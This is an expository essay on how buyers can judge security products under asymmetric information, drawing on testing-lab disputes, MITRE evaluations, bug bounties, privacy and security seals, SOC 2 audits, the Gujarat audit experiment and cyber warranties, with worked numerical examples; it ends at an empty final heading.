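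Vendors also influence the rules of testing. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) has more vendors than laboratories as members, as Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* notes. Its standard requires a laboratory to announce a test and publish a detailed plan beforehand. TechTarget reported that this lets vendors point out problems in the design. Advance notice can prevent mistakes, but it also gives vendors time to prepare, and NSS Labs refused to give it.

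### The dispute between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

In April 2016, CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike considered the tests inaccurate, partly because they had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then decided to test Falcon publicly and obtained a copy through another company. CrowdStrike's license terms barred customers from giving outsiders access and from performing "any competitive analysis" of its products.

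CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on February 10, 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its results at the RSA Conference, a major industry gathering. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication. The court found no sign that NSS Labs had known of another company's contract with CrowdStrike, or that its report contained trade secrets. CrowdStrike could answer a wrong result in public, but a delay would hurt NSS Labs more, because few people want to read about old versions of a product.

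The judge also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids form-contract clauses that stop customers from assessing a product's performance. The judge used the Act as evidence of the public's interest in test results, but did not decide whether it voided CrowdStrike's terms.

The published report gave CrowdStrike 74.17% and three of its rivals more than 99%, according to SecurityWeek. NSS Labs admitted at the time that it had not completed the test and that Falcon's rating might have been different if it had. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS Labs retracted the result in May 2019, apologized, and said it had tested Falcon without properly enabling the features that block attacks. The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so NSS Labs had reasons to make it besides accuracy. But buyers should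 probably still ignore the score, because NSS Labs had conceded from the start that the test was incomplete.

Vendors have good reason to fear a false result, which can do lasting damage to a good product because buyers who cannot judge the product usually cannot judge the test either. But if vendors can veto publication, buyers will see mostly favorable results. If every license contains the same ban, buyers also cannot infer much from a vendor's silence, since good and bad products look alike. It would be better to let vendors check the test settings and publish a reply, but not stop the report.

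A second lawsuit concerned who may test security products. In September 2018, NSS Labs accused CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO of boycotting laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's standard. CrowdStrike replied that NSS Labs was a "pay-to-play" business that obtained products by fraud. TechTarget reported that a judge dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged boycott damaged the market. NSS Labs could have amended its complaint but dropped the case that December.

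### Why large vendors left MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs security programs partly for the government, began its ATT&CK Evaluations in 2019. In these tests, MITRE imitates known hacking groups and records what each product detects. Vendors choose whether to take part, and MITRE tells them beforehand which threat it will imitate. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluation an open-book test. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that vendors in the 2024 round had a day to change their settings and try again.

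MITRE does not rank the products, which leaves vendors to rank their own. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% by counting detections more generously.

In 2024, MITRE added harmless background activity to its evaluation and began to count alerts. One vendor's product raised more than a million alerts across three scenarios, according to Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation To The True Cost*. Forrester also estimated the cost of storing the alerts if ransomware hit 10,000 computers, at $0.30 per gigabyte and one kilobyte per alert. The estimates ranged from $0.006 to about $471, which implies two alerts per computer for the quietest product and about 157,000 for the noisiest. Storage is a small expense compared with the staff time needed to read the alerts. At a minute per alert, one person would need about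 2,600 hours to read the noisiest product's alerts from a single computer.

The number of participants in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations fell from 29 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to put their resources into their products. *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* (Selvaraj, 2025) also praised the tests for helping Microsoft to improve. Microsoft had used its results in advertising as recently as December 2024.

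Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports other explanations. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that the tests took a lot of staff time, conceded that MITRE may have made them too hard, and said that a yearly forum with vendors had lapsed. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which stayed in, said the tests had become "vendor theater" for publicity. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) had offered a less flattering explanation for that year's departures, suggesting that many vendors stayed away because they could no longer tune their products to flag everything without hurting their results.

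The average score is not very informative once weak performers can leave. Techzine reports that two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024, while the average in 2025 was almost 100%. Suppose that 6 of 19 products score 95% and the other 13 score 40%, for an average of 57%. If the 13 leave, the average rises to 95% although no product has improved. But a vendor's absence doesn't prove that its product is weak. Palo Alto Networks claimed 100% detection in the two rounds before it left, and a vendor with a perfect score has little to gain from another test and could score lower.

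The 2025 results were also hard for buyers to interpret. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three of the 11 vendors blocked harmless activity, and that MITRE dropped one test because it was too hard to tell an attacker's actions from an administrator's. The dropped test suggests that even the testers struggled to define the right answer.

MITRE has since tried to repair the program. It formed an advisory council in February 2026. For that year's round, it promised a single scoring system and "no vendor-controlled results" (MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *RSAC Conference 2026*, 2026). Meanwhile, SE Labs launched a rival test called PIVOT. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants.

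PIVOT's testers follow each attack from start to finish, so buyers can tell a product that stopped an intruder from one that only detected it. SE Labs will let analysts at Forrester and Gartner examine the evidence. Testing began in July and was due to end in October. The results are expected in January 2027 and will describe the products as they were three to six months earlier. Their value will depend heavily on whether SE Labs publishes the bad results as well as the good ones.

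### Penetration tests

Instead of relying on a laboratory, a company can hire specialists to attack its systems in a penetration test. The quality of the test is also hard to judge, because a report that lists no serious flaws may mean that the system is strong or that the testers were poor. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, called such assessments a "badness-o-meter" in 2007, because the readings range from bad security to "we don't know".

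Suppose half of all networks have a serious weakness, which a good tester finds 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. A clean report from the good tester lowers the chance that the network has the weakness from 50% to 17%, while one from the poor tester lowers it only to 44%. The client sees the same clean report in both cases, and may well prefer the tester who charged less and reported nothing embarrassing.

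In 2012 Haroon Meer, another security specialist, called penetration testing a market for lemons. tl;dr sec's guide *Buying Security*, which draws on a survey of more than a hundred security professionals, reports that buyers had more confidence in the average vendor than sellers did. The guide treats the sellers' view as more reliable because they know the trade better, although they have a motive to think poorly of their competitors.

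A client can test the testers by planting flaws. If it hides ten realistic weaknesses in a copy of its system and the testers find only two, it has reason not to put much trust in a clean report from them. The planted flaws need to be about as hard to find as real ones, and creating them takes some skill.

### What an unclaimed bounty tells a buyer

In 2002, Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of finding a new flaw in it. A vendor can estimate this price by offering a bounty and raising it until someone reports a flaw. If a hacker claims a $20,000 bounty for a flaw in one product and nobody claims a $200,000 bounty for a similar flaw in another, the second product seems harder to break.

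But a bounty may go unclaimed because nobody looked. Suppose a search costs a skilled hacker $20,000 in time and has a 40% chance of finding a serious flaw in an insecure product and a 5% chance in a secure one. A lone hacker who considers the two kinds of product equally likely then expects a 22.5% chance of success. If the bounty is below about $89,000, the search isn't worth the effort, and buyers learn nothing about the product when the bounty goes unclaimed.

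A larger bounty attracts more searchers, although they compete for it. At $175,000, searching is just worthwhile for each of five hackers working independently, if all have an equal chance of winning when any of them succeeds. All five will fail 77% of the time with the secure product and 8% of the time with the insecure one. An unclaimed bounty is therefore evidence that the product is secure, because it is about 10 times as likely with the secure product as with the insecure one.

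The bounty can also work as a signal, because the maker of an insecure product can expect to pay about $161,000 in bounties, compared with about $40,000 for the maker of a secure one. We can add these payments to the costs in the running example and assume that buyers pay $300,000 for any product with such a bounty and $120,000 for one without it.

| What the maker does | Expected profit |
|---|---|
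| Builds a secure product and offers the bounty | $60,000 |
| Builds an insecure product and offers the bounty | $39,000 |
| Builds an insecure product and offers no bounty | $20,000 |

A maker who can choose the quality of its product would therefore choose to make it secure. This holds only if hackers have access to the product and trust the vendor to pay, which probably requires an outside judge and money set aside in advance. The bounty must also cover the flaws that buyers care about and compete with other offers, since a hacker who can sell a flaw to criminals for $500,000 may not report it for $175,000. The evidence also goes out of date, because an update can add a flaw the day after the search ends.

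### Whether AI makes inspection cheap enough

AI has made it easier to search for flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase over 2025 to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

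Buyers cannot tell from these counts whether software has become more or less secure. To judge that, they need to know how many flaws remain. Microsoft's 1,400 fixes could mean that its products had unusually many flaws or that it searched unusually hard, and either way those flaws are now gone from any computer that installs the updates.

Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain in a product. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 40 flaws on both lists. The second search found 40% of the flaws that the first found, so its 80 flaws are probably about 40% of all the flaws. That puts the total at about 200. The two searches together found 140, so about 60 remain. If only four flaws appear on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of 2,000, of which about 1,800 remain. That is 30 times as many, even though each search found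 the same number of flaws as before. Two similar AI models may find the same easy flaws, which would make the overlap large and the estimate too low.

Faster bug-finding also helps attackers. In Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs, the defender tests for 10 million hours and the attacker for 1,000. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up both equally, assuming all bugs are equally hard to find and the defender fixes every bug it finds before the attacker starts.

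| Speed-up for both sides | Share of bugs the defender finds | Remaining bugs the attacker finds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 63% | 37 |
| 500 times | 99.3% | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 99.995% | 0.05 |

On these assumptions, cheaper searching makes the program less secure at first and much more secure later, once the defender has found nearly all the bugs. Real bugs differ in how hard they are to find, so the hardest ones would probably last longer than the table suggests. Fixing bugs is also slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of a public list of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its models. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's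 maintainers. If that is typical, defenders are getting much less benefit than the table assumes.

The main question for buyers is whether they can search for flaws themselves. Suppose an AI scan finds a serious flaw in 90% of insecure products and 20% of secure ones. A clean scan is then eight times as likely for a secure product as for an insecure one, which is as much evidence of security as a buyer would get from about 24 years without a breach at the rates used earlier. If a buyer could get that evidence in an afternoon, the product would be much closer to a search good.

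The advantage may not last, because makers can run the same scan before they release a product and fix only what it finds. Their products would improve, but a clean scan would no longer show which makers had done more than that. Buyers would need a different or newer scanner, just as a laboratory needs attacks the vendor has not seen. They would also need access to the program, which customers of online services usually lack, and a license that allows testing. Even then, a scan would not reveal mistakes in how they had set up the program.

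## Deciding how much a certificate or seal is worth

Buyers who cannot inspect a product often rely on a certificate, a third party's statement that a product or firm meets a standard. A seal is a certificate displayed to customers, usually on a website. Certifiers, like testing laboratories, are hard for these buyers to judge, but a buyer can at least ask how often bad products get the certificate.

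### A rule for reading certificates

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If a share *p* of products is secure, and a share *a* of the secure products and *b* of the insecure ones hold the certificate, the chance that a certified product is secure is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), which is higher than *p* only when *a* is higher than *b*.

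Suppose 700 of 1,000 products are secure and 95% of them, or 665, pass certification. If 60% of the 300 insecure products also pass, 845 products are certified, of which 79% are secure. If 90% of the insecure products pass, only 71% of certified products are secure, hardly better than the 70% the buyer would expect without a certificate. The last column of the table values a secure product at $300,000 and an insecure one at $120,000, as in the running example.

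| Share of insecure products that pass | Chance that a certified product is secure | Chance that a product that failed is secure | Most a buyer would pay for a certified product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 11% | $292,000 |
| 60% | 79% | 23% | $262,000 |
| 90% | 71% | 54% | $248,000 |
| 95% | 70% | 70% | $246,000 |

A buyer who wants to be 95% sure needs a scheme that passes fewer than about 12% of insecure products.

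These figures assume that every maker applies. Most schemes are voluntary, and the makers of good products may have less need of them. Suppose the test passes 95% of secure products and 60% of insecure ones, but only 40% of secure makers apply, because the rest already have a good name, while 80% of insecure makers do. Certificates then go to 266 secure and 144 insecure products, so a certified product has a 65% chance of being secure, compared with 70% for all products. The test itself still favors secure products, but adverse selection among the sellers who seek certificates outweighs that effect.

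### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

Edelman found a case of this among websites. TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of sites' privacy practices in the 2000s. A site that paid up to $7,999 a year and declared how it handled personal data could show TRUSTe's seal to visitors. To find out whether certified sites deserved more trust, Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

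SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 certified sites untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the others. In terms of the rule, about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the seal and 0.17% of trustworthy ones did, so a visitor who saw the seal should have become more suspicious. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's members might have run more complicated sites, with more ways to fail an automated test, but certified sites still did worse when he compared only sites with forms or downloads.

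Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and his result depends on SiteAdvisor's criteria for a bad site. TRUSTe had no rules about how much email a site sent or what software the site offered, so a site could keep every promise TRUSTe required and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules, but better evidence that visitors were wrong to treat the seal as a sign of generally good conduct.

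TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, writing that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, that every certified site had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes rated sites too harshly. The 12% figure is not very reassuring by itself. For example, if 70% of applicants were sound and 95% of those passed, then about 72% of the unsound applicants must also have passed to give an overall pass rate of 88%.

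TRUSTe also responded to Edelman about four certified sites he had named. It wrote that two had left the program and that a third had appeared on its list because of a database error. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah, one of the two sites that had left, had held its certificate for at least 13 months. A tester who gave Maxmoolah an email address received 485 messages a week.

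Edelman reported that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had promised to re-examine certified sites every year but skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to settle for $200,000, or less than $200 per skipped check. This was a small penalty for a certifier that charged some sites thousands of dollars a year.

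A rival privacy seal, BBBOnline, did better in Edelman's study. Of the 287 sites with its seal, SiteAdvisor rated only three, or about 1%, as untrustworthy. BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about businesses, and to have a satisfactory record there. Edelman concluded that the seal had some positive value, but the evidence is thin. If BBBOnline's members had been no more trustworthy than other sites, three or fewer would still have been rated untrustworthy about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate of the seal's value was negative, though also too uncertain to show much.

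Stricter checking also limited BBBOnline's size. It had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates in total, and eventually closed the privacy program to new applicants.

In theory, visitors should learn to ignore a worthless seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggested that this takes time because people judge a seal by the sites that used to carry it. TRUSTe began with respectable companies, whose good conduct gave the seal a reputation that worse sites could later benefit from by buying it. The share of its certified sites that SiteAdvisor rated untrustworthy rose from zero in 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures include sites outside his main sample. Edelman had no old ratings, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

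### Putting security seals to the test

Some companies sell seals for security instead of privacy. They scan a customer's website for flaws, usually every day or week, and provide a seal for the site to display. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten of these companies, which charged between $84 and $2,388 a year. They found 8,302 websites with seals, more than a third of them shops.

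They matched 2,238 of these sites with sites of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal, and checked both groups for nine signs of good or bad security practice visible from outside. Only three differed by more than chance would explain, and two of those favored the sites without seals. For example, 11.9% of the sites without seals protected their forms against forged requests, compared with 6.4% of those with seals. Such signs are only a rough guide to whether an attacker could get in.

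For a more direct test, the researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. The team spent at most eight hours on each and found serious flaws in seven. At three of the four shops it examined, it could order goods at any price it chose. Nine volunteers are not a representative sample, and the team did not attack any sites without seals, so the result does not show whether sites with seals are more or less secure than others. It does suggest that a shopper should not take a seal to mean that a site is safe.

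The researchers also built a shop with 12 known flaws and obtained scans from eight of the companies. The best scanner found five of the 11 flaws it was meant to look for, and two scanners found none. A scanner that misses half of all flaws can still be useful, because a site fails if the scanner finds even one. If a scanner has a 40% chance of finding each flaw, a site with one flaw passes 60% of the time and a site with three passes only 22% of the time. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a scanner that cannot detect a certain kind of flaw will miss it on every site.

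Dishonest owners could also easily evade the scanners. The researchers added two lines to their server's settings so that it showed the scanners a harmless page while still showing shoppers the flawed shop.

Seals can even help attackers. When a site fails a scan and its owner does not fix the problem in time, most of the companies make the seal invisible. Shoppers see nothing unusual, since most sites have no seal. But the code that requests the seal is still in the page, and an attacker's software can find it. Van Goethem and colleagues visited the 8,302 sites every day for two months and saw the seal disappear or reappear on 333 of them. An attacker who noticed such a change could buy a seal from the same company, record the probes its scanner sent, and repeat them against the weakened site to find the flaw.

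The seal company therefore either points attackers to a vulnerable customer by hiding the seal or misleads shoppers by leaving it up. A grace period of a few days lets careful site owners fix the flaw before the seal disappears, but owners who ignore the warning remain exposed.

### Why certifiers go easy on sellers

Edelman argued that certification was lax partly because certifiers collect a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing when they reject an applicant.

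In his 2001 paper on security incentives, Ross Anderson described the same problem in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Under an older American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products for the departments that would use them. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor hires a commercial laboratory and can look for one that asks fewer questions, charges less or finishes sooner. Laboratories need a license, and the threat of losing it was supposed to keep them honest. But Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and did not think the scheme had performed satisfactorily in any of them. He suspected this was partly because careless laboratories faced no real penalties.

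Letting vendors choose their laboratory can make certificates less informative than the laboratories' average strictness suggests. Suppose 700 of 1,000 products are secure, and that one laboratory passes 95% of secure products and 10% of insecure ones, while another passes everything. If the makers of secure products split evenly between the two but every maker of an insecure product chooses the second, about 683 secure products and all 300 insecure ones get certificates. A certified product then has a 69% chance of being secure, slightly less than the 70% chance before testing. The strict laboratory's testing doesn't help buyers unless they know which laboratory issued each certificate and how the two differ.

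Anderson also pointed out that a certificate can leave a customer worse off. Suppose someone forges a customer's digital signature, and the customer wants an expert to examine the product that is supposed to prevent this. A court may be less willing to order the vendor to hand over its documents if the product has a certificate. He suggested, as a cynic's view, that this was why makers of products that shift liability onto users were keen on the Common Criteria.

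A certificate can provide little information even when the certifier is honest and careful. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri published a model of an honest certifier that has no competitors, can measure quality perfectly, and announces in advance what it will reveal and what it will charge. He showed that such a certifier can make the most money by revealing almost nothing.

For example, suppose 100 sellers have already made their products, whose values to buyers are spread evenly between $0 and $200,000. If the certifier publishes the exact value of each product it examines, sellers of poor products will not pay for an examination. The certifier earns the most, $2.5 million, by charging $50,000, which attracts the sellers of the better half of the products. Uncertified products then sell for $50,000, the average value of the worse half, so a seller whose product is worth $100,000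 gains just enough from certification to cover the fee.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. If buyers assume that a product without one is worthless, all 100 sellers need one. Certified products sell for their average value of $100,000, and the certifier can charge nearly that much, so it earns almost $10 million. Buyers learn nothing about which products are better. Lizzeri showed more generally that a certifier prefers to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and Edelman cited this result as a match for TRUSTe's low standards.

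The example assumes that buyers treat a missing certificate as a very bad sign. They did not do so with website seals, which most sites lacked, but the assumption is more realistic when large customers refuse to deal with a supplier that has no certificate.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, whereas Anderson saw competition between laboratories as the problem. The two accounts are compatible because buyers in Lizzeri's model know what each certifier has promised to reveal, while buyers of evaluated products cannot see how thorough a laboratory was. A strict laboratory therefore gains little and loses customers to a lenient one.

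### SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

American companies that sell software to large businesses now usually need a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security. The supplier describes its systems and lists its controls, such as backups and background checks on employees. The accounting firm is supposed to design its own tests, examine the evidence and write its own conclusions. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. As with the Common Criteria, the supplier chooses and pays the firm that examines it.

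The accounting profession does check the firms that issue assurance reports. According to the *Peer Review Summary* (2025) from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), firms in the AICPA's review program must have their work reviewed once every three years. A firm that signs 100 reports a year would issue 300 between reviews. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes closer scrutiny for firms that do SOC 2 work, in which a specialist also checks whether the reviewer reached the right conclusion.

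Delve, a startup that had reached a valuation of $300 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits. In March 2026, an anonymous author, writing as an employee of one of Delve's clients, alleged that hundreds of its clients' SOC 2 reports had involved no real examination. According to the author, Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and audit firms signed them without checking (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

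The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, and 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the client's response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. They also all stated that there had been no significant changes in people, roles or responsibilities. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in the description of its company.

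Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the allegations. It said that Delve gives auditors a draft and access to the evidence, and that independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It attributed the similar wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that auditors supply.

About two weeks later, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologized to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free new audits and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. But he also wrote that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretenses to steal the data.

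Templates explain identical descriptions of controls well, but identical findings much less well. Even if each client had a 99% chance of having no significant change in staff or roles during the whole period, the chance that all 259 had none would be only 7%. But Delve's chief executive said in an email, which DeepDelver reproduced, that the leaked reports were drafts. If auditors later tested the controls and rewrote the conclusions, the drafts would prove much less. How the author got the documents affects how far to trust the author's motives, but not whether the sentences match.

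The case had consequences before anyone had settled these questions. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, and that one of the founders described this as parting ways. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named three clients that had announced they were moving to rival platforms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them might be legally liable.

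DeepDelver's account of selling with such a report is also useful to buyers, if it is accurate. Quite a few large customers recorded that the report existed without looking at it. Others asked for the results of the penetration test the supplier claimed to have commissioned. The supplier had only run an automated scan, so it could not answer honestly and lost several deals. Those customers learned more by requesting one underlying document than they did from the report.

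The price might have been another clue. DeepDelver wrote that Delve's first offer was $15,000 and its final offer was $6,000, which also included certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour.

### How Gujarat got more honest audits

The strongest evidence that a certification scheme can be repaired comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain factories to submit a yearly emissions audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. Under the rules, auditors needed fresh approval every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and analysis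 would have cost about 40,000 rupees at many of them, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

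Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and other fine particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

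The next table combines the results for all pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as within the limit | 65% | 14% |
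| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

An auditor's approval raised the chance that a reading was clean by only 10 percentage points under the old rules, from 56% to 66%, but by 30 points under the new rules.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new rules was also lower by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters had cut their emissions.

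Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they could not say how much each one contributed. Auditors working under the new rules reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argued that the changes depend on one another. A factory that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, whatever the fee. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

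Repeat visits are fairly cheap for the amount of cheating they can expose. If inspectors repeat one in five readings at random, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. The repeats add 20% to the cost of measurement if each costs as much as the original reading.

The same approach should work for the parts of a security audit that a second examiner can recheck, such as whether a company's laptops are encrypted, whether it can restore its backups and whether former employees still have access to its systems. A judgment that the company's overall security design is sound would be much harder to recheck, because two competent examiners could disagree about it in good faith.

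Gujarat's regulator also had powers that security buyers lack. It could order a factory to close or cut off its electricity, and about 10% of the factories had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. A software supplier that disliked its randomly assigned auditor could switch to an easier certificate, unless its customers agreed to reject that certificate. Large customers or insurers could perhaps run such a pool together, financed by a flat fee from every supplier, but they would have to insist that suppliers use it.

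### Questions to ask about a certificate

A buyer can rarely find out exactly how many bad products a scheme passes. The answers to these questions give some idea:

- What did the certifier examine, and when? A SOC 2 report covers the controls the supplier listed, which may not include the one that matters to a particular customer. A certificate for last year's version may say little about this year's.
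- Has anyone submitted a product with known flaws? A certifier could arrange this itself and publish the results. They would be more informative than its overall failure rate, which also depends on how good the applicants were.
- Which sellers apply? If the best-known firms do without the certificate, the buyer should compare certified products with uncertified ones before assuming that certification is a good sign.
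- Who chose the certifier, and did the seller try any others? A seller that changed certifiers after a bad result should be able to explain why.
- Would the fee pay for the work? A buyer can ask how many hours the examiners spent and divide the fee by that number.
- Who repeats the certifier's checks, and how many certificates has it withdrawn? In January 2006, on SiteAdvisor's ratings, about 53 of TRUSTe's 1,554 certified sites were untrustworthy. Two withdrawals in ten years look very few beside that.
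- What does the certifier lose if it is wrong? Edelman noted that TRUSTe's terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certificates, and that BBBOnline's disclaimed liability for the sites it listed.

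## Reading a security warranty as a signal

A cyber warranty is a security vendor's promise to pay a customer if the product fails in a specified way. Unlike a certificate, whose fee is the same whether or not the product later stops attacks, a warranty costs the vendor nothing until the product fails. It is therefore cheaper for vendors of good products, as Spence required of a signal. Woods and Moore (2020) added in *Cyber Warranties* that a vendor can offer one without waiting for courts or legislators to act.

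WhiteHat Security, a company that audited software, announced an early security warranty in 2014. If a customer was hacked, WhiteHat would refund its fees and pay the first $250,000 of the customer's costs. WhiteHat's founder, Jeremiah Grossman, argued that such guarantees could rid the industry of snake oil.

### How large the payout has to be

In the running example, secure products cost $200,000 and insecure ones $100,000, and buyers pay $300,000 for a product with a trusted signal and $120,000 for one without. The breach rates used earlier were 2% a year for the secure product and 10% for the insecure one, so a one-year warranty that pays $1 million after a breach costs the secure seller $20,000 on average and the insecure seller $100,000.

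| Payout after a breach | Secure seller's profit with the warranty | Insecure seller's profit with the warranty | Who gains by offering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | Both |
| $3 million | $40,000 | −$100,000 | Secure sellers only |
| $6 million | −$20,000 | −$400,000 | Neither |

In this example, an insecure seller will spend up to $180,000 on any signal that makes it look secure. Its breach rate is 10%, so a warranty's payout must exceed $1.8 million to deter it. A secure seller can spend up to $100,000 and has a 2% breach rate, so it can offer a payout of up to $5 million. Any payout between $1.8 million and $5 million therefore lets buyers tell the two apart. If sellers can also choose their quality, the secure seller can spend only $80,000, and the upper limit drops to $4 million.

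This signal need not be wasteful, unlike schooling in Spence's example, because the buyer receives the payout. If buyers add the expected payout to the price they offer, the secure seller recovers the full cost of its warranty and the upper limit disappears. The lower limit rises to $2.25 million, because an imitator also collects the higher price.

These payouts are 6 to 17 times the product's price. If every price and cost were a tenth as large, the payouts could be too, so a $1 million warranty might be a strong signal on a $100,000 product but a weak one on a $1 million product.

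The calculation also assumes that the vendor pays after every breach. If exclusions limit payment to one breach in ten, the headline sum has to be ten times as large, between $18 million and $50 million. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) lists 21 vendors that had announced warranties, and the highest limit was $10 million.

The breaches a warranty excludes also matter. If the most skilled attackers get past good and bad products equally often, a warranty that covers only their attacks costs the vendors of both the same, so buyers can't use it to tell the products apart, however large the payout.

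### What price and coverage reveal together

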